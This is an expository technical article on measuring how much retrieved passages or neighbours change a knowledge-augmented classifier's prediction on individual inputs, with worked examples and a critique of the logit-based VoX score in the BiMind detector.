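# Measuring how much retrieved knowledge changes a classifier's decision on individual instances

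## What is being measured, and on what kind of model

A knowledge-augmented classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input using material retrieved from outside that input. The most familiar kind is the automated fact-checker, which takes a claim, searches a collection of documents, selects a few passages and returns a verdict, typically "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Others sort questions by topic, rate the sentiment of reviews or flag false news stories. The retrieved material, or retrieved knowledge, can be text passages, facts from a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between entities), or earlier examples that resemble the input.

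A contribution score measures how much the retrieved knowledge, or one piece of it, changed a classifier's prediction on one input. A reader of a fact-check may want to know whether the verdict depended on the passages shown next to it. A developer may want to find inputs where retrieval makes the prediction worse. Researchers have proposed quite different scores for these purposes, and two scores can give conflicting results for the same prediction. Much of the conflict comes from how the classifier takes in the retrieved knowledge and what it would output without it.

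### From claim to label

The system first retrieves evidence by ranking the stored passages by how well they match the claim. Sparse methods such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the claim. Dense methods convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and rank passages by the dot product or cosine of their embedding with the claim's. A system can also merge the two rankings, as Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues did in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026). Their fact-checker then passes at most eight passages to the language model that judges the claim. In one condition they used a graph of entities to find extra candidate passages, but the judging model still received only the passages' text.

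The next step is injection, where the knowledge enters the classifier. The simplest way is to paste the passages into a language model's prompt beside the input. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Knowledge Filtering for Retrieval-Augmented Discriminative Tasks*, using sentences from Wikipedia for grammar, question-type and sentiment classification. The full version of their system runs the model once per retrieved sentence and uses a weighted sum of the resulting label probabilities to make the final prediction. This makes scoring easier because each sentence's contribution is a separate term in the sum. In a single long prompt, the passages interact inside the model, so their individual contributions can't be read off directly.

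Knowledge can also enter as embeddings. Zhang, Vraga and colleagues (2026), in *BiMind*, built a detector of incorrect information that stores an embedding of every training text. For a new input, BiMind finds the nearest stored texts, averages their embeddings, and computes from the average a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each coordinate of the input's own representation $h$:

$$h_E = h \odot (1 + \tanh \gamma) + \beta$$

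The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the neighbours can scale a coordinate by any factor between 0 and 2 before shifting it. BiMind sends $h$ and $h_E$ to separate output layers, called heads, so every input gets one prediction without neighbours and one with them. Zhang and colleagues propose a contribution score, VoX (Value-of-eXperience), which is the true class's raw score from the head with neighbours minus its raw score from the head without them.

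An older design merges the class scores obtained from separate passages. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Meta Learning for Low-Resource Text Classification*, encoded each of five Wikipedia passages together with the input, scored every class against each encoding, and averaged the scores. They also describe two systems from 2021 that injected knowledge as features. One enriched a sentence's embedding with embeddings of the entities it mentions. The other looked up knowledge-graph embeddings by string matching and used them to set the classifier's starting parameters. Such features can't be removed by deleting a sentence from a prompt, so getting a prediction without the knowledge requires altering numbers inside the model or training a second one.

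Whatever the route, a classifier of the usual design ends with one raw score per label, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the label with the highest probability becomes the prediction. Only differences between logits matter here: adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Some language-model classifiers return nothing except a written verdict. A researcher can then observe a flip, meaning a change of label between the runs with and without the knowledge, but no smaller shift.

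### What average accuracy hides

If a classifier has the same accuracy on a test set with and without retrieval, retrieval may have done nothing, or it may have corrected 20 decisions in every 100 and made another 20 wrong. The change in accuracy is the share of inputs corrected minus the share made wrong. It also does not reflect cases where the right label's probability rose from 0.55 to 0.95, or where one wrong label replaced another.

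*Return or Revise?* (2026) reports both flows for question answering, and the same counts can be made for classification. With one retriever, a revision step repaired 9.32% of draft answers and corrupted 3.05%, for a net gain of 6.27 points. Ranking the passages better increased the repairs but left the corruptions about the same. The corruptions could not have been detected from the net gain alone. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) studied a classification task in which language models judged whether a research idea is novel enough for a top conference. In one condition, the models also received five abstracts of related work. On a test set that mixed human and machine-generated ideas, the abstracts raised gpt-5.4's macro-F1 (a measure of classification quality that weights each class equally) by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. That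 figure alone is consistent with a model that ignored the abstracts or one that changed many verdicts in both directions.

Averages can also vary widely between datasets. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same prompt with and without retrieved evidence. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, rose by 20.1 points on ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims, and fell by 19.4 on ClimateCheck, which collects climate posts from social media. On SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims, it rose by only 0.3. Evidence probably still matters to this model on scientific claims, because its SciFact accuracy rose by 18 points when the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with passages chosen by human annotators. The 0.3-point rise doesn't show how many individual verdicts the retrieved passages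 changed, or in which direction.

An average can even move in the opposite direction from most inputs. On LIAR, one of the news datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, VoX was positive for about 61% of inputs, but accuracy fell from 59.9% for the head without neighbours to 57.7% for the head with them. On the MC Fake dataset, VoX was positive for only about 40% of inputs, but accuracy rose slightly, from 86.5% to 87.35%. Accuracy depends only on the predicted labels, so it changes only through inputs whose label changes, and those inputs may differ from the rest.

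Accuracy also cannot show where an error arose. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. Retrieval returned the sentence that refutes it. The judging model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule then found no passage supporting that verdict and changed the result to "not enough information". With small stores of annotated evidence, the system gave this label to 34 claims that had a definite answer, and in 33 of these cases the complete evidence had reached the model. The model itself abstained in 15 of the 33, and the validation rules overturned a definite verdict in the other 18. Anyone who computes a contribution score for such a system has to specify whether it measures the effect on the model's own verdict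 or on the final label, since the passages may change the verdict greatly without changing the label.

### Two neighbouring questions, and the problem of "without"

A contribution score concerns only what the system retrieved for the input at hand. It is easy to confuse with two other kinds of attribution. Attribution to input words credits the label to words in the claim itself, such as "incapable" in the Labor Day example. Attribution to training examples traces a prediction back to the examples that shaped the model's weights. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) treats this second kind as a way to uncover the parametric knowledge behind a prediction, meaning the knowledge stored in the model's weights during training. The distinction is less clear in BiMind, where the retrieved neighbours are themselves training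 texts, but VoX measures only the effect of supplying those texts again at prediction time, not their earlier effect on the weights.

Parametric knowledge also makes "without the knowledge" hard to define. Most contribution scores compare the actual prediction with one made using a baseline in place of the retrieved knowledge: an empty evidence field, a second model trained without retrieval, or unrelated text. At baseline, a classifier can usually still draw on relevant information stored in its parameters. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the annotated evidence for 300 claims and supplied items written for other claims instead. Although these items gave no proper grounds for a verdict, a judging model with 9 billion parameters still returned one on 43 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the reference label.

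Memory may not explain all such cases, because the wording of a claim can indicate its label. Usmanova and colleagues trained a logistic regression on weighted word counts from the claims alone. It had no pretraining, yet it reached 60% accuracy on ClimateCheck, compared with 35% for random guessing. A prediction made without retrieved knowledge therefore reflects both information stored in the model's weights and cues in the input, and both affect any score that subtracts this prediction.

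### A worked example

In a simplified, invented example, a classifier labels the claim "The town's bridge opened in 1931" as either "supported" or "refuted". The true label is "refuted". Retrieval returns three passages. Passages A and B both report that the bridge opened in 1934, and passage C gives its length. With no passages, the classifier assigns "refuted" a probability of 0.30. With any selection that includes A or B, the probability is 0.80. Adding C never changes the probability.

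The with/without difference, the output with the retrieved knowledge minus the output without it, is 0.50 on the probability scale, and the label changes from "supported" to "refuted". Many researchers prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is zero at a probability of one half and has no upper or lower limit. In log-odds, the prediction moves from −0.85 to 1.39, a shift of 2.23. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is positive exactly when the classifier predicts that class. With two labels, the margin of "refuted" equals its log-odds. With three or more, they differ because log-odds compare a class with all the others combined, while the margin compares it only with the strongest of them.

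Suppose the fact-checker cites passage A as the source of its verdict. Passage A does contradict the claim, so the citation looks right, but it may not be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, as opposed to sounding plausible. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) takes this distinction from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg and applies it to citations. It defines a faithful citation as one that supports the statement and also had a causal influence on it. A model can fail the second condition by producing its answer from memory and then attaching a passage that happens to agree.

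### Five approaches and what divides them

Researchers have tried to measure the influence of retrieved knowledge in five main ways. The first is to run the classifier with and without the knowledge and take the difference. The second is to express the rise in the correct label's log-probability in bits. The third, used when several passages arrive together, is to divide the credit among them, either by leave-one-out, which deletes one passage at a time, or by Shapley values, which average a passage's marginal effect over every order in which the passages could be added. The fourth, content replacement, keeps the passages in place but replaces their content with random, false or altered material. The fifth is to infer the knowledge's influence from the model's internals, such as attention weights, gates and activations.

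Users of these methods disagree about what should replace the retrieved knowledge when it is removed. An empty evidence field is easy to produce, but a model always trained with passages may behave oddly without them. Filling the field with unrelated text may distract the model.

They also differ in how they treat overlapping passages. In the bridge example, deleting either A or B alone leaves the probability at 0.80 because the other passage remains. One can conclude that neither passage matters, or that each should be credited with half of the 0.50.

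The deepest disagreement is over whether a shift in the output is evidence of how the model arrived at its label. Abbas and colleagues found that the most informative signal they tested was a contrast between the model's output with and without its passages, but they concluded that even this signal tracks what the model knew more than what it used. That limitation hardly matters for some purposes, such as filtering passages. Qiang and colleagues mark a passage as harmful when adding it raises the model's perplexity (a measure of how improbable the model finds its output) beyond a set ratio, and a filter built on those marks only has to improve the predictions. But a developer who shows readers a contribution score as the reason for a verdict needs the score to reflect how the model reached that verdict.

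## Comparing the prediction with and without the knowledge

The simplest measure of what retrieved knowledge contributes is how much the output changes when the classifier runs on the same input without it. This comparison doesn't depend on how the knowledge enters the classifier, so it works for passages in a prompt and for graph embeddings mixed into a hidden layer. It also works for commercial models whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Because it treats the retrieved material as a whole, it doesn't require dividing credit among overlapping passages. Someone deciding whether retrieval is worth using wants to know what the classifier would do without it. They would also want to check other scores, such as those based on attention weights, against that result.

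The idea is older than retrieval-augmented models. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, used it for classifiers whose inputs were rows of attributes, such as age or income. They compared the probability of class $y$ given the full input $x$ with the probability the classifier would give if it did not know one attribute, $A$. Most classifiers can't accept a missing value, so they tried each possible value $a_s$ in turn and averaged the predictions, weighting each by how common the value is:

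$$p(y \mid x \setminus A) \approx \sum_s p(A = a_s)\, p(y \mid x \leftarrow A = a_s)$$

Retrieved passages have no short list of possible values to average over. This is one reason work on retrieval tends to use an empty field or a second model as the baseline.

### Three scales for one difference

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offered three ways to express the gap between the two probabilities. The difference of probabilities subtracts one from the other. The information difference subtracts their base-2 logarithms and gives a result in bits. The weight of evidence subtracts their log-odds, also in base 2, though natural logarithms would change only the unit.

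In the bridge example, the passages raised the probability of "refuted" from 0.30 to 0.80. Suppose that for a second claim, the retrieved passages raise the probability of the correct label from 0.98 to 0.999.

| Scale | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.98 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of probabilities | 0.50 | 0.019 |
| Information difference (bits) | 1.42 | 0.028 |
| Weight of evidence (natural log) | 2.23 | 3.01 |

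On the first two scales, the passages had a far larger effect on the bridge claim. On the third, they had a larger effect on the second claim, because its odds rise about twentyfold (from 49:1 to 999:1) while the bridge claim's odds rise about ninefold. A developer who sorted inputs by the passages' contribution would rank these two claims in opposite orders depending on the scale.

The information difference also depends on which label the researcher scores. The wrong label's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.20 on the bridge claim, a change of −1.81 bits, and from 0.02 to 0.001 on the other claim, a change of −4.32 bits. The second claim therefore shows the larger shift when the researcher scores the wrong label. With two labels, the other two scales give both labels the same size of change with opposite signs.

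The argument for log-odds comes from Bayes' rule. Evidence multiplies the odds of a label by a fixed factor, which is how much likelier the evidence is if the label is true than if it is false, so it adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the prediction started. Evidence strong enough to move a prediction from 0.30 to 0.80 would move one at 0.98 only to about 0.998. On the probability scale, the second change is 28 times smaller, although the evidence is the same, because the classifier was already almost sure. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, by Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, later built a method of explaining models on the weight of evidence.

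But a trained classifier need not update as Bayes' rule prescribes, and log-odds magnify small errors in probabilities near 0 or 1. A move from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as 2.30, slightly more than the entire shift in the bridge example, but few classifiers' probabilities are likely to be accurate enough near 1 for the difference to mean much. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0 or 1. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko avoided this with the Laplace correction, which pulls each probability slightly towards an even split among the classes. Log-odds seem better for comparing the strength of evidence across inputs, and probabilities for judging how much a reader's confidence in a verdict should depend on that evidence. Reporting the starting probability along with the score lets a reader convert between the two measures.

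### When the label changes and when it doesn't

If we compare only whether the label is right in each run, the inputs fall into four groups: right in both runs, wrong in both, right only with the knowledge, and right only without it. In *SALKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) counted the inputs in each group for two models answering 1,241 multiple-choice commonsense questions. One model read only the text, and the other also received facts from a knowledge graph.

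| Outcome | Without the graph | With the graph | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | wrong | right | 10.64% |
| Hurt | right | wrong | 9.43% |
| Right both times | right | right | 46.01% |
| Wrong both times | wrong | wrong | 33.92% |

The accuracies of the two models differ by only 1.21 points, but on a fifth of the questions one model was right and the other wrong. Each of these helped or hurt questions is a flip. The only other flips are questions that both models got wrong by choosing different answers.

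McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the helped and hurt groups. If the knowledge made no systematic difference, it would be as likely to help as to hurt, so the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *Skill Following* (2026) applied the test to language-model agents that can retrieve stored skills while they work. In one of the worst cases it reports, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model retrieved skills on 66 programming tasks. Retrieval turned one wrong solution right and 31 right solutions wrong. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 1.5 times in 100 million. The split in the table above is 132 questions to 117, and a coin would give one at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The results for those two models are therefore little evidence that the graph helped on balance,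 although it may have mattered a great deal on particular questions.

Totals of correct predictions with and without the knowledge give only a minimum for the number of decisions that changed. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 63 claims sampled from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. It labelled 51 correctly from the claim alone and only 24 with retrieved evidence, so at least 27 verdicts must have gone from right to wrong. With evidence chosen by annotators, it labelled 55 correctly.

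The size of a contribution score doesn't determine whether the label flips, because the score measures only how far the prediction moved, and a flip also depends on where it started. If the knowledge raises the probability of the correct label in a two-label task from 0.55 to 0.95, the log-odds grow by 2.74 but the predicted label stays the same. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 adds only 0.08 to the log-odds but changes the predicted label. The knowledge makes a correct prediction wrong exactly when it lowers the true label's margin by more than the margin's starting value.

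With three or more labels, even the sign of a score can mislead. Suppose "refuted" is correct and starts at 0.40, with "supported" at 0.35 and "not enough information" at 0.25. The passages raise "refuted" to 0.45 and "supported" to 0.50, leaving "not enough information" at 0.05. The correct label gains on both the probability and log-odds scales, but the prediction changes from correct to incorrect. The log-probability margin of "refuted" over "supported" falls from 0.13 to −0.11 because most of the probability lost by "not enough information" goes to "supported".

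### Scoring the true label or the predicted one

The scores so far use the true label, which is known for a test set but not for a new claim. A fact-checker working on a new claim can instead score the label that the classifier predicted with the knowledge. This measures how far the knowledge supported the verdict, whether or not the verdict was right. If both passages in the bridge example were mistaken and the bridge did open in 1931, the true-label score would be −0.50 but the predicted-label score would still be 0.50.

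With two labels, the final label gets a positive score whenever the knowledge changes the prediction, whether it corrects the prediction or makes it wrong. Readers can therefore use a predicted-label score to see that a verdict depended on the passages, but not to tell whether the passages were misleading. Researchers also need to say which run supplied the label, because scoring the label from the run without knowledge reverses the sign when the prediction changes.

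### SalKG: using the difference to train a classifier

Chan and colleagues used a true-label score to train a classifier to predict when a knowledge graph was worth using. For each question and answer choice, their system extracts a small part of ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts. Depending on the design, this part contains the neighbours of the concepts in the text or the two-step paths from the question's concepts to the answer's. A text encoder converts the question and choice into one embedding, a graph encoder converts the extracted facts into another, and a final network uses both to score the choice. The comparison model has no graph encoder, so its final network uses only the text embedding. Chan and colleagues trained the two models separately.

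Their score for an answer choice $a$ is a difference of probabilities whose direction depends on whether the choice is correct:

$$s(a) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{KG}}(a) - p_{\text{No-KG}}(a) & \text{if } a \text{ is correct} \\ p_{\text{No-KG}}(a) - p_{\text{KG}}(a) & \text{if } a \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A positive score thus always means that the graph moved the probability in the right direction. Chan and colleagues turned the score into a "coarse explanation", which is 1 if the score exceeds 0.01 and 0 otherwise. They chose this threshold from values between 0.01 and 0.05 because it worked best on development data. In one example, the question is where soldiers who are not deployed eat their food. For the wrong choice "neighbor's house", the graph's paths linked "soldier" and "food" to "house", and the explanation was 0.

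Chan and colleagues also tried using only the first model, with its graph embedding replaced by zeros, instead of a separate second model. With BERT as the text encoder and PathGen as the graph encoder, the classifier trained on the resulting targets reached 56.3% on the development questions, compared with 60.7% when the targets came from two models. They think this failed because zeros carry no information about how a model without the graph would answer.

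An oracle that is given the correct explanations at test time shows how much the explanations could improve accuracy. For each answer choice, it uses the graph model's probability if the explanation is 1 and the text-only model's if it is 0. With BERT and PathGen, the oracle answered 68.57% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.44% for the text-only model, 56.65% for the graph model, and 57.45% for an average of the two models' predictions.

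The oracle's accuracy is higher than 66.08%, the share of questions that at least one of the models got right. This is possible because the oracle chooses which model's probability to use separately for each answer. Suppose A is correct, the graph model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, and the text-only model gives them 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. Both models are wrong, but the oracle takes 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.15 for C, and answers correctly. It can only do so because the explanations were computed using the correct answer, so its accuracy is a ceiling that no usable system should be expected to reach.

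The learned version, SalKG-Coarse, uses an additional network to predict the explanations, the 0s and 1s, which it learns from the training questions. At test time, the network's output, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each model's prediction receives. Across six combinations of text and graph encoder on the same benchmark, SalKG-Coarse beat the best of the two models and their average by 0.5 to 1.7 points. When Chan and colleagues trained it on random 0s and 1s instead, accuracy was 1.9 to 4.1 points lower, so the real targets contained something learnable. But for the pair of models in the table of outcomes, SalKG-Coarse scored 56.65%, the same as the graph model alone. The graphs marked 1 and 0 were also hard to tell apart by simple properties, because they averaged 126 and 121 nodes respectively and had almost the same number of links per node.

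Chan and colleagues also made "fine" explanations by scoring individual nodes or paths, for instance by leave-one-out, and marking the top tenth as useful. A classifier trained on these alone often did worse than the ordinary graph model. They suspect it learned to focus on parts of the graph even for questions where the graph doesn't help. A hybrid that first predicts whether to use the graph gave the largest gain, 2.76 points, with RoBERTa and a graph encoder called Relation Network.

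### Noise from training two models

Two separately trained models can differ because of their random seeds as well as the retrieved knowledge, which affects both SalKG's scores and the oracle. The seed sets the random starting values and the order of the training examples, so two models with different seeds will disagree on some inputs even if neither has any retrieved knowledge. An oracle choosing between two such text-only models would also beat both of them. Chan and colleagues compared their oracle with the two models and the average of the two, so it is unclear how much of its 12-point advantage over the graph model came from the graph.

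The noise can be large on individual inputs even when accuracy barely changes. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, trained BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different labels on about 8% of inputs, though their accuracies differed by 0.1 points. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, compared runs of RoBERTa-large, one of the text encoders in SalKG, using five seeds per task. Pairs of runs agreed on 94.78% of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions but on only 67.6% of the items in COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects.

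Some training runs fail. *Persuasion Index* (2026) trained RoBERTa with ten seeds on each of several datasets, and on one of them accuracy averaged 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139. If a failed run supplied the predictions without knowledge, most of the resulting contribution scores would reflect that failure. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the text-only BERT model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.34 points across three seeds, about twice the 1.21-point difference between the models in the table of outcomes. They used up to nine runs for each SalKG result, but they averaged the accuracies, which doesn't make the score of any individual question more stable.

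Repeated training can measure the noise if the averaging takes place input by input. A researcher trains $k$ models with the knowledge and $k$ without, and scores input $i$ by the difference between the two average probabilities of its true label:

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} p^{\text{with}}_{i,r} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} p^{\text{without}}_{i,r}$$

The control comes from Zhong and colleagues, who devised it for comparing large models with small ones. Group A contains half of the models with knowledge and half of those without, and group B contains the rest. When the same difference is computed between these groups, the effect of the knowledge cancels out and only noise from training remains. If large scores are more common in the real comparison than in the mixed one, the excess is evidence of a real effect. In their study, BERT-Large appeared worse than BERT-Base on 4.5%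 of inputs when they compared a single pair of models. With ten pretrained models of each size and five fine-tuning runs for each, they could establish only that the true share was at least 1.2%.

Confirming a small effect requires training many models. If changing the seed moves a probability with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about 800 models with the knowledge and 800 without for an average difference of 0.01, SalKG's threshold, to be two standard errors from zero. Many of the 0 and 1 labels near that threshold are therefore probably arbitrary. A network trained on thousands of these labels can still learn from the general pattern, but a single label is poor evidence about its question.

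Seeds are not the only source of variation, because a different sample of training data would also have produced a different model. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that averaging models trained on resampled data reduced disagreement between models trained on different samples on every train/test split tested. Averaging models that differed only in their seed did not reduce it consistently.

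Running one model twice, with and without the knowledge, removes training noise from the comparison, although deleting the knowledge may leave the model with an input unlike any it saw in training. Language models that sample their answers still vary from run to run, but a researcher can easily measure this variation by repeating the call. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) did so for 1,248 questions that a model had answered wrongly with some of the supporting paragraphs missing. Adding the paragraphs corrected 335 answers, while asking again with the same incomplete evidence corrected 17. Thirteen questions were corrected both ways, so the added paragraphs can't be clearly credited with those corrections.

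## The Value-of-eXperience score of a two-head classifier

Training two models adds noise to a contribution score, and emptying one model's evidence field may give it an input it never learned to handle. BiMind instead trains a single model with two heads, one that predicts with neighbours and one that predicts without them. Zhang and colleagues published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, after a first version in April.

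### How BiMind reaches a verdict

BiMind splits the input text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a transformer, a network in which each token's representation draws on the other tokens through attention weights. The attention geometry adapter adds an offset to each attention score based on the two tokens' parts of speech (verb, noun, adjective, adverb or other). The transformer returns one vector per token, and BiMind takes the largest value in each coordinate across these vectors to form $h$, the encoding that both heads share.

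BiMind uses a separate pretrained encoder, SentenceTransformer, to compute the embeddings for retrieval. It retrieves the three training texts closest to the input by cosine similarity, and two learned linear maps turn the average of their embeddings into the scale and shift that change $h$ into $h_E$. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the embeddings carry no labels, so the classifier gets no direct information about whether the retrieved texts were false. It has to learn in training which regions of the embedding space tend to contain false texts.

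The content head reads $h$ and the knowledge head reads $h_E$. Both also receive a vector $c$ of other content features:

$$z_0 = W_0[h; c] + b_0, \qquad z_E = W_E[h_E; c] + b_E$$

Here $z_0$ and $z_E$ are the two heads' logits, and each head has its own weights $W$ and biases $b$. A gate then computes a number $g$ between 0 and 1 from $h$, $h_E$ and the entropy of each head's probabilities (entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when the classes are equally likely). The final prediction comes from a blend of the logits:

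$$z_F = g\, z_0 + (1-g)\, z_E$$

A gate value near 0 means that the knowledge head decides almost alone.

Training uses cross-entropy, the standard loss that penalises a low probability for the correct label, plus a term that pulls the heads together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\hat y_0 \,\|\, \hat y_E) + D_{\text{KL}}(\hat y_E \,\|\, \hat y_0)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is zero when the two heads output identical probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues removed the term, accuracy on ReCOVery, a set of COVID-19 news articles, fell from 89.7% to 87.2%.

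### The score and its results

For an input $x$ with true label $y$, the score is

$$\text{VoX}(x) = z_E[y] - z_0[y].$$

Zhang and colleagues interpret a positive value as knowledge raising the model's confidence in the correct class, a negative value as knowledge lowering it, possibly through noise, and a value near zero as knowledge having little effect. They argue for the two-head design on the grounds that earlier detectors fed the text and the retrieved material into one classifier, which left no separate prediction to compare. They give the example of a counterfeit Labubu toy, known as a Lafufu, which the content head identifies as a real Labubu and the knowledge head labels correctly. With two heads, a developer can compare predictions on every input by adding one output layer, and both predictions come from the same encoder and training run.

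VoX was computed on four datasets. ReCOVery articles average about 500 words and MC Fake articles about 300. MM COVID contains social media posts of about 25 words, and LIAR contains claims of about 17.

| Dataset | Mean VoX | Inputs with positive VoX | Content head accuracy | Knowledge head accuracy | Fused accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCOVery | +0.47 | 84.24% | 85.22% | 87.19% | 87.19% |
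| MM COVID | +0.97 | 83.29% | 81.70% | 90.45% | 90.72% |
| MC Fake | −0.08 | 39.91% | 86.50% | 87.35% | 87.42% |
| LIAR | +0.07 | 60.56% | 59.90% | 57.70% | 58.29% |

On ReCOVery and MM COVID, VoX and accuracy agree in direction but differ greatly in size. The ReCOVery percentages are consistent with a test set of 203 articles, which would mean that VoX was positive on 171 articles while the number of correct predictions rose by only four, from 173 to 177.

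On the other two datasets, mean VoX and the change in accuracy have opposite signs. Mean VoX is negative on MC Fake, where the knowledge head is more accurate than the content head, and positive on LIAR, where the knowledge head is less accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the LIAR result to noisy knowledge, but noise that lowers accuracy would not by itself raise the average logit of the true class.

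Even a sound score can disagree somewhat with accuracy, because accuracy changes only when the predicted label changes. The knowledge head may also favour one label. On LIAR its macro-F1 was 47.30%, against 58.78% for the content head, which suggests that it gave most claims the same label. Such a head would raise the true-class logit on every claim that has that label and lower it on the rest, and about 55% of LIAR's claims belong to the larger class. The score itself may also contribute to the disagreement.

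### A shift that softmax ignores

Adding the same amount to all of a head's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but changes VoX by that amount. Suppose the first of two classes is correct, the content head outputs logits of 2 and 0, and the knowledge head outputs 3 and 4.

| Measure for the correct class | Content head | Knowledge head | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Probability | 0.88 | 0.27 | −0.61 |
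| Log-probability | −0.13 | −1.31 | −1.19 |
| Margin | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The knowledge made a confident correct prediction wrong, yet VoX is +1, which is supposed to mean that knowledge increased confidence in the correct class. The correct class's logit rose, but the other class's logit rose by four. The opposite error can also occur. If the knowledge head outputs 1 and −3 instead, VoX is −1 even though the probability of the correct class rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

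With two classes, VoX splits into two parts. If $M$ is the margin of the true class and $\bar z$ is the mean of the two logits, then

$$\text{VoX} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta M + \Delta \bar z,$$

where $\Delta$ is the knowledge head's value minus the content head's. In the worked example, half the margin change is −1.5 and the mean logit rises by 2.5, which gives +1. Only the margin affects the prediction. The averages for MC Fake and LIAR are so close to zero that a difference of a tenth of a logit in the heads' mean outputs would be enough to reverse either sign.

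Researchers who study feature attribution have known about this problem for years. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, pointed out that a unit contributing equally to every class has no effect after softmax. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, and concluded that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

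Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. This left the network's probabilities unchanged. They then used Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the regions behind a prediction, to locate a football, a maze and a dog. The heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the top left corner in every case, while those computed from probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas altered the network on purpose, but they note that the same problem could arise by accident, because the altered network has the same loss as the original and further training would not remove the added term.

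BiMind's training doesn't constrain common shifts either. The cross-entropy, the agreement term and the entropies that enter the gate all depend only on probabilities. After blending, a shift in either head adds the same constant to both fused logits, so the final prediction doesn't change. As *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) observes of image classifiers, there is "no training pressure" to relate such shifts to features of the input.

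In a two-class linear head like those in BiMind's equations, the gradients of the loss with respect to the two logits are equal and opposite. Adam, the training algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, therefore changes the two rows of output weights by equal and opposite amounts, so without weight decay their sum stays at its random starting value. The mean logit is half the output of these summed weights, so a different seed could produce different VoX values even if it led to identical probabilities.

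The remedy is to use a measure that cancels the shift. The log-probability of a class is its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, so

$$\Delta \log p_y = \text{VoX} - \Delta \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The last term cancels any shift common to both logits. *DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for reasoning language models, removes such shifts the same way when it compares two softmax outputs. The difference in margins also works, because subtracting one logit from the other cancels any constant added to both. *Not Just a Black Box* recommends subtracting the average across classes, which with two classes gives half the margin. All of these need only the logits that BiMind already produces, so anyone with a trained copy could recompute the scores without retraining it.

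### What the validation supports

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the common shift isn't small in practice, so it could be harmful. When they checked VoX against other measures, its Pearson correlation with the change in margin was 0.54, which they call strong. All four datasets have two labels, so if the mean logits had never changed, VoX would equal half the margin change on every input and the correlation would be 1. At 0.54, the margin change accounts for about 29% of the variance in VoX, and the other 71% would have to come from changes in the mean logit.

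This calculation assumes the margin was the true class's logit minus the other class's. If it was instead the gap between the top class and the runner-up, regardless of which was correct, or was computed from probabilities, part of the shortfall would have a different cause.

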